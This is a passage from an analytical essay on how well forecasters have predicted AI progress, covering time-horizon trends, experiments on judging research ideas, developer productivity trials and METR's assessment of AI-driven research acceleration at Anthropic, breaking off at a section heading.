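The table compares the long-run rate with a doubling every four months, roughly the pace of the newest models in early 2025. The GPT-5 measurement comes from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, the next two from Cotra, and the last from Kinniment and colleagues.

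| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour | about 1 hour |
| August 2025 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours (GPT-5) |
| November 2025 | 2.2 hours | 4 hours | about 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 3 hours | 6.7 hours | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| November 2026 | 7.2 hours | 32 hours | up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

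The forecast based on the four-month rate was much closer. The comparison is imperfect because METR made the November measurements on new and harder tasks, and the February figure was very uncertain. But the seven-month forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four, more than the 2.3 that ErnestScribbler's analysis would allow for.

Anybody can do this arithmetic, so the skill lay in choosing the doubling time. The long-run rate was based on six years of data. The faster rate was at first based on only six data points, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an analysis from early 2026. By then the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The analysis predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but in November METR still put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

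A forecaster who can't tell whether the doubling time is four months or seven can still make a useful forecast for the next six months, but not for the next five years. The four-month forecast exceeds the seven-month one by a factor of 2^(*t*/4 − *t*/7), with *t* in months, which is 1.6 after six months, 2.4 after a year, 4.4 after 20 months and 86 after five years. Over 20 months, a compromise of 15 hours would have been within a factor of about two of either forecast. Todd often compromised in this way, and the resulting forecasts were too low because progress stayed on the faster trend.

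### Greenblatt's two revisions

Forecasts published by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, show how hard the choice was at the time. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought there was about a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029. Greenblatt also saw a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, possibly reaching an eight-hour horizon by August.

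GPT-5 came out in August with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered the 25% to about 15%. The horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. But a single jump when OpenAI released o3 could have caused the faster pace, so Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

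A time horizon that starts at GPT-5's and doubles every 170 days reaches about 15 hours by late November 2026. Doubling every 135 days gives about 25 hours, which is much closer to METR's figure of 27 hours. GPT-5 persuaded Greenblatt to expect slower progress, but it was almost exactly on the faster, four-month curve and was disappointing only to people who had thought even faster progress was likely.

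Some of those people had good reason to revise their views. An accelerating curve published with *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. A commenter on tdo's post took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against that curve. The commenter was right about it, since the longest 80% horizon was only about three hours in May 2026.

In early 2026 Greenblatt revised an earlier forecast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives a probability of just under 30% by the end of 2028 for a milestone slightly weaker than full automation. Greenblatt's figure for full automation was about 26%, almost the same as at the start of 2025. Several new models in a row had exceeded Greenblatt's expectations, and AI systems had completed software projects that would take a person months, provided the results were easy to check.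 An AI can write tests for such a project and keep correcting its work until it passes them, so it can usually recover from a bad decision along the way.

Greenblatt also identified a specific error. Greenblatt had expected the 50% horizon on software tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas to be only four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it appeared to be about 20 times as long. The error is useful feedback on one part of the forecast, though the main question remains open. Greenblatt's probability went down and then back up, which is compatible with good forecasting because new information can justify a change in either direction. But it moved by ten percentage points or more twice in about a year, and Greenblatt described the new estimates as "pretty reflectively unstable".

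### Real work

The factor of 20 is a reason to be cautious about any single horizon figure. Progress looks smooth when METR averages over a couple of hundred tasks, but a model's chance of completing a particular task depends heavily on what kind of task it is. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured its own agents on work inside the company. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs trained models. A forecaster could not have predicted such different results from the time horizon alone.

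Performance on real work also seems to lag well behind the benchmark trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their employees' tasks with those the benchmark trend implies for the same models. The implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's measured horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the measured horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

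These ratios are uncertain, partly because the implied horizons are estimates that Naam derived from Epoch AI's index. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If a quarter of a company's requests are impossible or too vague to satisfy, no model can reach 80% overall. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore, and Faisal reports that it had roughly tripled since June. A forecaster who extrapolated the benchmark trend would have overestimated both how useful these models were to the companies and how quickly their usefulness was improving.

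Two other tests also show that a leading benchmark score doesn't guarantee good work. Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index. METR asked models to design tests of AI that it could use in its own research. Faisal writes that METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use, although the best model was "borderline above the bar" and every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend to this progress yet.

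### Why old curves stop working

Benchmarks have to be replaced once models saturate them, and replacements are expensive. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR added longer ones in January 2026, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. METR had to use estimated human completion times for 29% of the tasks in the January set, and for most tasks in the set it introduced in November.

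When the test tasks change, it is hard to tell whether an old forecast was right. In March 2026, Cotra raised January's end-of-year forecast from 24 hours to more than 100. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the forecast Cotra abandoned. Perhaps Cotra overreacted to one surprising model, or perhaps the best models would have exceeded 100 hours on the kind of tasks Cotra had in mind. Nobody can tell which from the published figures, so Cotra gets little feedback from a forecast that was precise when it was made.

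Developers also change what they work on. Epoch AI points out that the measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. A trend in these subjects partly reflects companies' focus on them, and it could slow if that focus shifted.

The rate of progress may also change because AI now does some of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this effect at one company, which redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If AI is speeding up its own development, outsiders have to extrapolate the trend without seeing how the process behind it is changing.

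### Curves or judgement

There is a good case for trusting extrapolated trends over experts' impressions. Trend rules did about as well as individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, and a formula gives the same answer every time, unlike Goldberg's clinicians. Extrapolation would also have corrected some large errors. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected 80% time horizons to reach eight hours in 2030 at the earliest, but even the slow seven-month doubling trend would have reached eight hours by late 2027.

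Choosing which curve to extrapolate takes judgement. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Without equal units, there is no fact about whether progress is steady or accelerating. For example, a time horizon that goes from one hour to two, four and eight is accelerating if measured in hours but steady if measured in doublings. This objection is strongest against claims about "capability" in general. It matters less to someone forecasting a particular score, who can use any scale that predicts the score well.

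The forecaster still has to decide where the trend begins. At the start of 2025, the best published score on FrontierMath was 2%, or about 25% if one includes OpenAI's newly announced o3 model. By the end of the year it was about 41%. Continuing the trend at a constant speed along the S-shaped curve to September 2026 gives a forecast of about 90% if it starts from 2%, and about 55% if it starts from 25%. The actual score was 94%.

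The forecast that included o3 was much worse than the one that didn't, although including it would have seemed more careful because it used the latest information. One result can't establish a rule for choosing starting points. But a forecaster who had written down both forecasts in January 2026 would have learned within nine months which was better, and could have done the same for dozens of other benchmarks.

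## Experiments on whether researchers can predict research results

A new research idea has no past scores to extrapolate, so researchers have to use their judgment to predict whether it will work. In machine learning, they can often test the idea within weeks, so experimenters can check these predictions far sooner than forecasts of human-level AI.

### Picking the better of two ideas

For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 researchers to predict which of two ideas had scored better. They took the pairs from conference papers that had tested both ideas on at least three benchmarks, and counted the idea that did better on most of those benchmarks as the winner. A pair might be two ways to jailbreak a language model, or get it to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse.

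The researchers had written 19 papers each on average, and about two thirds had published on the topic they judged. Five people judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, about as often as a coin toss would be.

With only 45 pairs, the experts could have been unlucky. A group that is right 60% of the time would get 22 or fewer right in about one test out of 12. Wen and colleagues also describe these pairs as a challenging subset. The experts may have had modest skill, but there is no sign of it in their majority vote.

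Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate person on each topic after seeing the results, and these five people were right 60% of the time. This doesn't show that a few experts were skilled, because if five people tossed coins for nine pairs, the luckiest would get about 69% right on average. The experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time on average, only slightly more than the 69% expected from five coin-tossers. The chance rate is above 50% because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

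Language models did no better at first. GPT-4.1 was right on about 52% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs, even when it could look up related papers. Wen and colleagues then trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 other pairs, and its accuracy rose to 77%. On the 45 pairs the experts judged, it got 29 right (64.4%), seven more than the experts. That lead could be luck, but the result on the full test set is too strong to be explained by chance. At least one idea in every test pair came out after GPT-4.1's original training data ended, so the model is unlikely to have remembered the results.

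The descriptions therefore contained evidence about which idea would win, and the relation was stable enough for a model to learn it from past ideas and apply it to new ones. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that models trained on past outcomes have been the best at predicting research ideas. It's less clear how well this works for unpublished ideas. On 33 of them, each paired with an existing method, the trained system was right 63.6% of the time, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

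People did better on yes-or-no questions about 100 advances in AI research, answering 73% correctly in a test reported in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). GPT-4o, an older model, got 52.5% with the same evidence. But many of the advances had already happened when the participants joined. The organisers told them to skip any they recognised, but they could still have half-remembered some results. It may also be easier to tell whether an advance is feasible than to choose between two methods that both seemed good enough to publish.

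### Forecasting AI's effect on programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, on how much AI tools speed up programmers. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, then a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for that task. Economists and machine learning experts also forecast the overall effect after reading a detailed description of the trial. Most could earn up to $50 for an accurate answer, and some could earn $100.

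| Forecaster | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| 34 economists | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

For a task that took 100 minutes without AI, the machine learning experts expected 62 minutes with AI, but on average it took 119. The confidence interval for the measured effect is wide, from 2% to 39% more time, but even the lower end is a slowdown.

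The developers were much better at forecasting how long individual tasks would take. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise. Programmers learn how long each task took when they finish it, but they never see how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. After weeks of using the tools, the developers still believed AI had saved them time.

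The economists and machine learning experts made an understandable mistake in assuming that results from one setting would hold in another. Earlier experiments had found that AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, but on artificial tasks. The trial used large, mature projects that the developers knew well, and Becker and colleagues found evidence that both features contributed to the slowdown. All 88 experts answered the same question, so the trial is a single test of their judgement.

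Newer tools probably do save time. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, although both confidence intervals included a slowdown. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, since some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason.

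The blogger TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI saved developers in the second trial 12% of the time on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% on all tasks. If that difference is real, the developers could identify tasks where AI would help more without knowing how much time it would save.

People still report much larger gains than the trials have measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, which would cut task time by two thirds. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work. METR suspects, without much confidence, that its staff answered more realistically because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

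### One idea against 150 attempts

Researchers who propose a method are implicitly predicting that it will work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) collected 30 such proposals from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a training method that would reduce a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in a small open model. Chen and colleagues carried out the proposals and scored them on several benchmarks.

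AI agents worked on the same failures in teams of five for up to 48 hours. They could see the score of every method they tried and build on one another's results. The best AI method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that the researchers had worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. For three of the seven, no human proposal improved every benchmark without harming the model's general abilities.

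This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas or could predict which would work. The researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a score, and Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison for that reason. The agents also had far more attempts, about 150 for each failure compared with about four human proposals. Suppose every idea, whether from a person or an agent, had the same chance of being the best. The chance that the best one came from an agent would be

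150 / (150 + 4) ≈ 97%

for one failure, and about 83% for all seven. The agents would therefore probably have won every time even if their ideas had been no better on average. Benchmark scores also contain random error, which inflates the highest of 150 scores more than the highest of four.

Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by starting 30 teams of agents from the human proposals and letting 30 other teams choose their own direction. Both groups performed about equally well, so the researchers' judgement about where to start seems to have added little. However, the agents could abandon a proposal after a fair trial, and all the teams had read the same literature. The study covers only failures that benchmarks can measure, so its results may not apply to alignment as a whole.

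### Agreement without outcomes

Many AI safety proposals have no score that could settle which is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore used the opinions of experienced researchers as the correct answers. An AI model wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5. Four people rated each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

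At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only ratings given with strong confidence. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had rated one proposal at least two points above the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested did so 60% of the time.

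The 77% figure measures agreement among researchers, not accuracy, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. It also overstates how often researchers agree about proposals in general, because the pairs of proposals were chosen where somebody saw a clear difference.

Agreement puts only loose limits on accuracy. Suppose two researchers agree on 77% of pairs, and one proposal in each pair really is better. On the 23% where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. On the rest, they are either both right or both wrong. Their average accuracy is therefore

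(share of pairs on which both are right) + 0.23 / 2

The first term, the share of pairs that both people get right, can be anything from 0 to 0.77, so their average accuracy could be anywhere between 11.5% and 88.5%. Lower agreement limits accuracy more tightly. Two people who agree on only 53% of pairs can't be right more than 76.5% of the time on average. Similarly, widely scattered forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can't all be close to the truth.

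Researchers might share a false belief about which methods work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that some alignment research is so hard to check that people and AI agents could both miss the same systematic errors and become confident in a wrong conclusion. Ratings of ideas can also fail to predict results. Kanke (2026) cites a study in *rTaste* in which experts rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from researchers. When other researchers carried out the ideas, the models' advantage disappeared.

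Discussion among researchers can still correct some mistakes. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading a proposal and 9% to somebody not knowing about earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which only experiments could resolve.

### Feedback, novelty and visible scores

The table compares five of these judgements. People were most successful when the work was familiar and they regularly learned the outcome.

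| Judgement | Familiarity | Feedback on similar cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a programming task will take | Own project | After every task | Correlation of about 0.6 |
| How much time AI will save | New tools | None on what the other condition would have taken | Predicted a saving, found a slowdown |
| Which of two ideas scores better, judged by experts | At least one recent idea | Mostly from reading papers | 48.9% right |
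| The same 45 pairs, judged by a trained model | At least one recent idea | 6,000 known outcomes | 64.4% right |
| Which safety proposal is better | New proposals | Rarely a clear result | 53% initial agreement, accuracy unknown |

Researchers usually get more feedback on familiar work, so the human results can't show whether familiarity or feedback matters more. Experiments on AI models separate the two better. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 thousands of known outcomes, and it became much more accurate at judging new ideas. Feedback on similar cases can therefore partly make up for a lack of familiarity.

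In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models design a series of machine learning experiments, which a separate AI system carried out. They measured how much computing time each model needed to match the best human expert. Normally the models could check their progress against a score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four of the tasks, both models they tested became less efficient, by 51% and 60%, though with so few tasks these drops could be due to chance.

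Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the score of the next experiment in a series after seeing the earlier scores. The models' errors were well below those of a rule that repeated the last score, and about halfway between that rule's error and the lowest error that random variation allows. The models showed genuine forecasting skill by the standard of beating a simple rule, but they could use recent results from the same task.

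### Choosing projects over years

Judging a pair of short summaries is very different from choosing a research project. A scientist may think about an idea for months, run small tests, change the plan and drop it if the early results are bad. The experts recruited by Wen and colleagues spent nine minutes on other people's ideas. Both ideas in a pair had also survived long enough to appear in a paper, and a researcher could be excellent at rejecting hopeless ideas but unable to rank two good ones. Choosing a project also means deciding which problems matter. TasteVal doesn't test this because it gives every participant the same problem.

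The objection is a good reason not to conclude from these experiments that experienced researchers lack judgement, but it doesn't show that they have it. Choosing projects provides worse feedback than the experiments did. A researcher who finishes two projects a year would need more than 75 years to get the 153 outcomes needed to distinguish somebody who is right 60% of the time from somebody tossing a coin. Researchers also rarely learn what would have happened to the projects they rejected. And a project may succeed because a talented team worked hard on it, even if the original idea was mediocre.

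A fair test would record researchers' predictions and then run the rejected projects too. Kanke did this with AI agents, which read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. The agents predicted whether each experiment would meet a stated threshold and ranked them, and then other AI systems attempted them all. The predictions beat a base rate. But judged against the experiments that AI reviewers found most valuable, the agents' top-ranked choices did not prove better than the experiments they had written down first.

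Researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of the unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used. At that rate, running the same test with people would take almost 16,000 hours of work for 153 ideas.

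## Forecasting how fast AI will speed up its own development

Forecasters seem to have almost no chance to develop genuine expertise in predicting takeoff. It will happen at most once, so they have no earlier cases to learn from. Past data is also an unreliable guide by definition, because takeoff changes the process that produced it. More promisingly, forecasters can split takeoff into parts and check some of them.

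| Part | How to check it | Does it resolve? |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up researchers now | Randomised trials, staff surveys | Yes, but trials are getting harder to run |
| How much progress extra research buys | Records of research effort and model improvement | Slowly, and mostly inside companies |
| How far limited computing power holds research back | Records of experiments | Partly, and mostly inside companies |
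| Whether AI can take over the last human tasks | No direct check until it happens | Once |

Anyone can also track the overall pace of progress through benchmark scores, but the pace alone doesn't show how much AI contributed to it.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how the first three parts fit together. Models improve because developers use more computing power in training and because they find better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the work on algorithms, that work has to go more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Let *s* be the share of ordinary progress that comes from algorithms, and *m* the number of times faster they now improve:

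overall speed-up = (1 − *s*) + *s* × *m*

For an overall speed-up of 2, *m* is 3 if algorithms account for half of ordinary progress and 2.5 if they account for two thirds. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If so, with a fixed supply of computing power, the pace at which algorithms improve is proportional to the square root of research labour. AI would then have to make researchers four to nine times as fast for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI might have to make researchers about ten times as fast to sustain that pace for several months.

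Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimated range of four to nine. But the match is weak evidence, because the range depends on how much labour matters relative to computing power. It would become 8 to 27 if labour mattered half as much as computing power, and about 3 to 5 if it mattered twice as much. Staff reports are also unreliable, as METR's first trial with programmers showed. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

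### Early forecasts of acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey on takeoff. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold before 2029. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a median estimate of 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that physical computing power was unlikely to build up faster, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up.

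The organisers also asked for forecasts that assumed AI had reached certain milestones. The median forecast was 20.5% among experts and 18% among superforecasters if AI could outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Assuming high scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, made little difference because many participants already expected AI to achieve such scores by 2027.

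METR concluded that success on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. When forecasters assumed this success, the superforecasters' median more than doubled, while the experts' hardly moved. Taken literally, the experts' figures mean that they either already thought the milestone very likely or considered it almost uninformative about acceleration. But these are medians of very small groups whose members sometimes disagreed by several orders of magnitude. Nobody can score a conditional forecast if the condition is never met, and agreement between the groups wouldn't show that either was right.

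The experts and superforecasters remained far apart on what would follow. For four extreme events, including a doubling of world energy use in one year and a disaster on the scale of COVID, the experts' median probabilities were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold acceleration did not close the gap. The groups were partly answering different questions, because experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while superforecasters were divided about this.

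The fourth survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, in late 2025, asked about AI research in more measurable terms. Its best-known result is the forecast of AI performance on hard programming problems, which a new model exceeded soon after the survey closed. The panel also forecast the size of the world's largest data centres, which bears on how far computing power will limit research. The median expert expected total capacity to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year. Superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts and the public 83.

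These forecasts will resolve, but even together they are not a forecast of takeoff. Data centres are used for many things besides AI research, and newer chips do more work with the same electricity. The panel also gave a 5% chance that by the end of 2027 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of $10 billion. Such valuations might reflect either very capable AI or investors' excitement.

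### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the first substantial test of these ideas, which METR carried out at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR's team, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

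METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The exact figure depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

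METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI, and guessed about 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Lorica adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

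The pace of improvement on an index can be measured, though with uncertainty. How much of that improvement is due to AI depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed without it, which nobody observed. The programmers in METR's first trial also had to estimate how fast they would have worked without AI, and they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR's estimate doesn't settle the pilot's question either. That question requires two years of progress at an average of three times the 2018 to 2024 rate, and the deadline is the end of 2028. If we ignore the difference in baselines, a company that made two years' worth of progress in one year would have to make four years' worth in the next to meet that threshold.

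### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project had published unusually explicit forecasts of this acceleration, so METR's estimate tested the group's model. The group forecasts several milestones, including an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A more demanding milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI than employ a team of the best human researchers without AI. The table shows the median dates forecast by two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

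| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates in the last row are earlier even though the milestone is harder. The comparison isn't perfect, because the group clarified in August that its forecasts assumed development would go as fast as technically feasible.

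In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier, mainly because time horizons were growing faster than it had assumed. A new AI model had also impressed Kokotajlo, and he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

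By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, known as uplift. An uplift of 2 means that engineers work twice as fast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a simple version in which the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate:

uplift after *t* months = 1 + (*u* − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Here *u* is the uplift today and *d* is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

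The forecast date depends heavily on the starting uplift, which is hard to measure. METR's second trial with programmers suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low. In April, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With the same doubling time and target, raising the starting uplift from 1.2 to 4 moves the forecast from May 2029 to September 2027.

The full model adds a feedback loop. As AI becomes more capable, it does more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments, an ability the group calls research taste. Algorithms then improve faster, which makes the AI more capable still. Takeoff speed in the model depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves, and the group's members disagree about that rate. Studies of researchers' judgement help little, because judgement is hard to score even in experienced people.

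In August, three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues considered somewhat encouraging. METR published its estimate less than three months later. If Anthropic's progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. The speed-up was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August the group had judged that events overall were running behind that scenario.

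Some events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance will happen. But nobody has measured the 1.7 directly, so the surprise is a reason to doubt that estimate as well as the model. If Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.3, near the bottom of the range METR considered plausible, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24.

Cotra calculates that if AI made all researchers work twice as fast, algorithms would improve about 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms supply half of ordinary progress, overall progress would be only 1.2 times as fast. To reach 1.7, researchers would have to work almost six times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Either AI was helping researchers far more than Kokotajlo had estimated, or faster research speeds up progress more than this calculation assumes, or METR's figure is too high.

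Lifland and colleagues considered whether the model had wrong parameter values or a faulty structure, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusion. The December revision looks like a mistake in hindsight, because it moved the forecast dates later largely on the assumption that AI would speed up research less before it could automate coding.

They estimated the new dates in several ways. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the old model's simulated futures that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November, which gave a median of February 2027. The forecast moved later when they also required the futures to match a smaller speed-up in May.

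The agreement between these methods offers limited reassurance, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data. Selecting the simulated futures that match METR's figure also assumes that the old model was basically sound and just had unlikely settings. If its structure was wrong, those futures may be a poor guide to what comes next.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

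Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, notes that the missing parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing.

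Outsiders can therefore learn METR's conclusion but can't check its reasoning. If AI's true share turns out to be 40%, METR can find out which evidence misled it, while outside forecasters can only learn to trust METR less. Outsiders don't even have all the evidence about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz observes that the scores of publicly released models are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

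The gap between public and private knowledge had already mattered in August. In its public risk report, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below 2, in which Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

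Anthropic's safety policy has a separate threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met if the company observes *or expects* AI to double the pace. In an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. Outsiders who had forecast when this would happen were partly forecasting what Anthropic would come to expect.

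People inside AI companies had been predicting rapid automation of research for some time. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project noted that some company researchers it respected expected this sooner than it did, but it gave their claims little weight. That caution was reasonable, because the researchers had a stake in the answer and could not show their evidence, but it was a mistake if METR is right. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz criticises forecasters for being surprised, pointing out that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's assessment.

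Inside access does not guarantee forecasting skill. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Insiders get more feedback than outsiders, but neither group has yet shown a long record of forecasting acceleration accurately.

### Erdil's longer forecast

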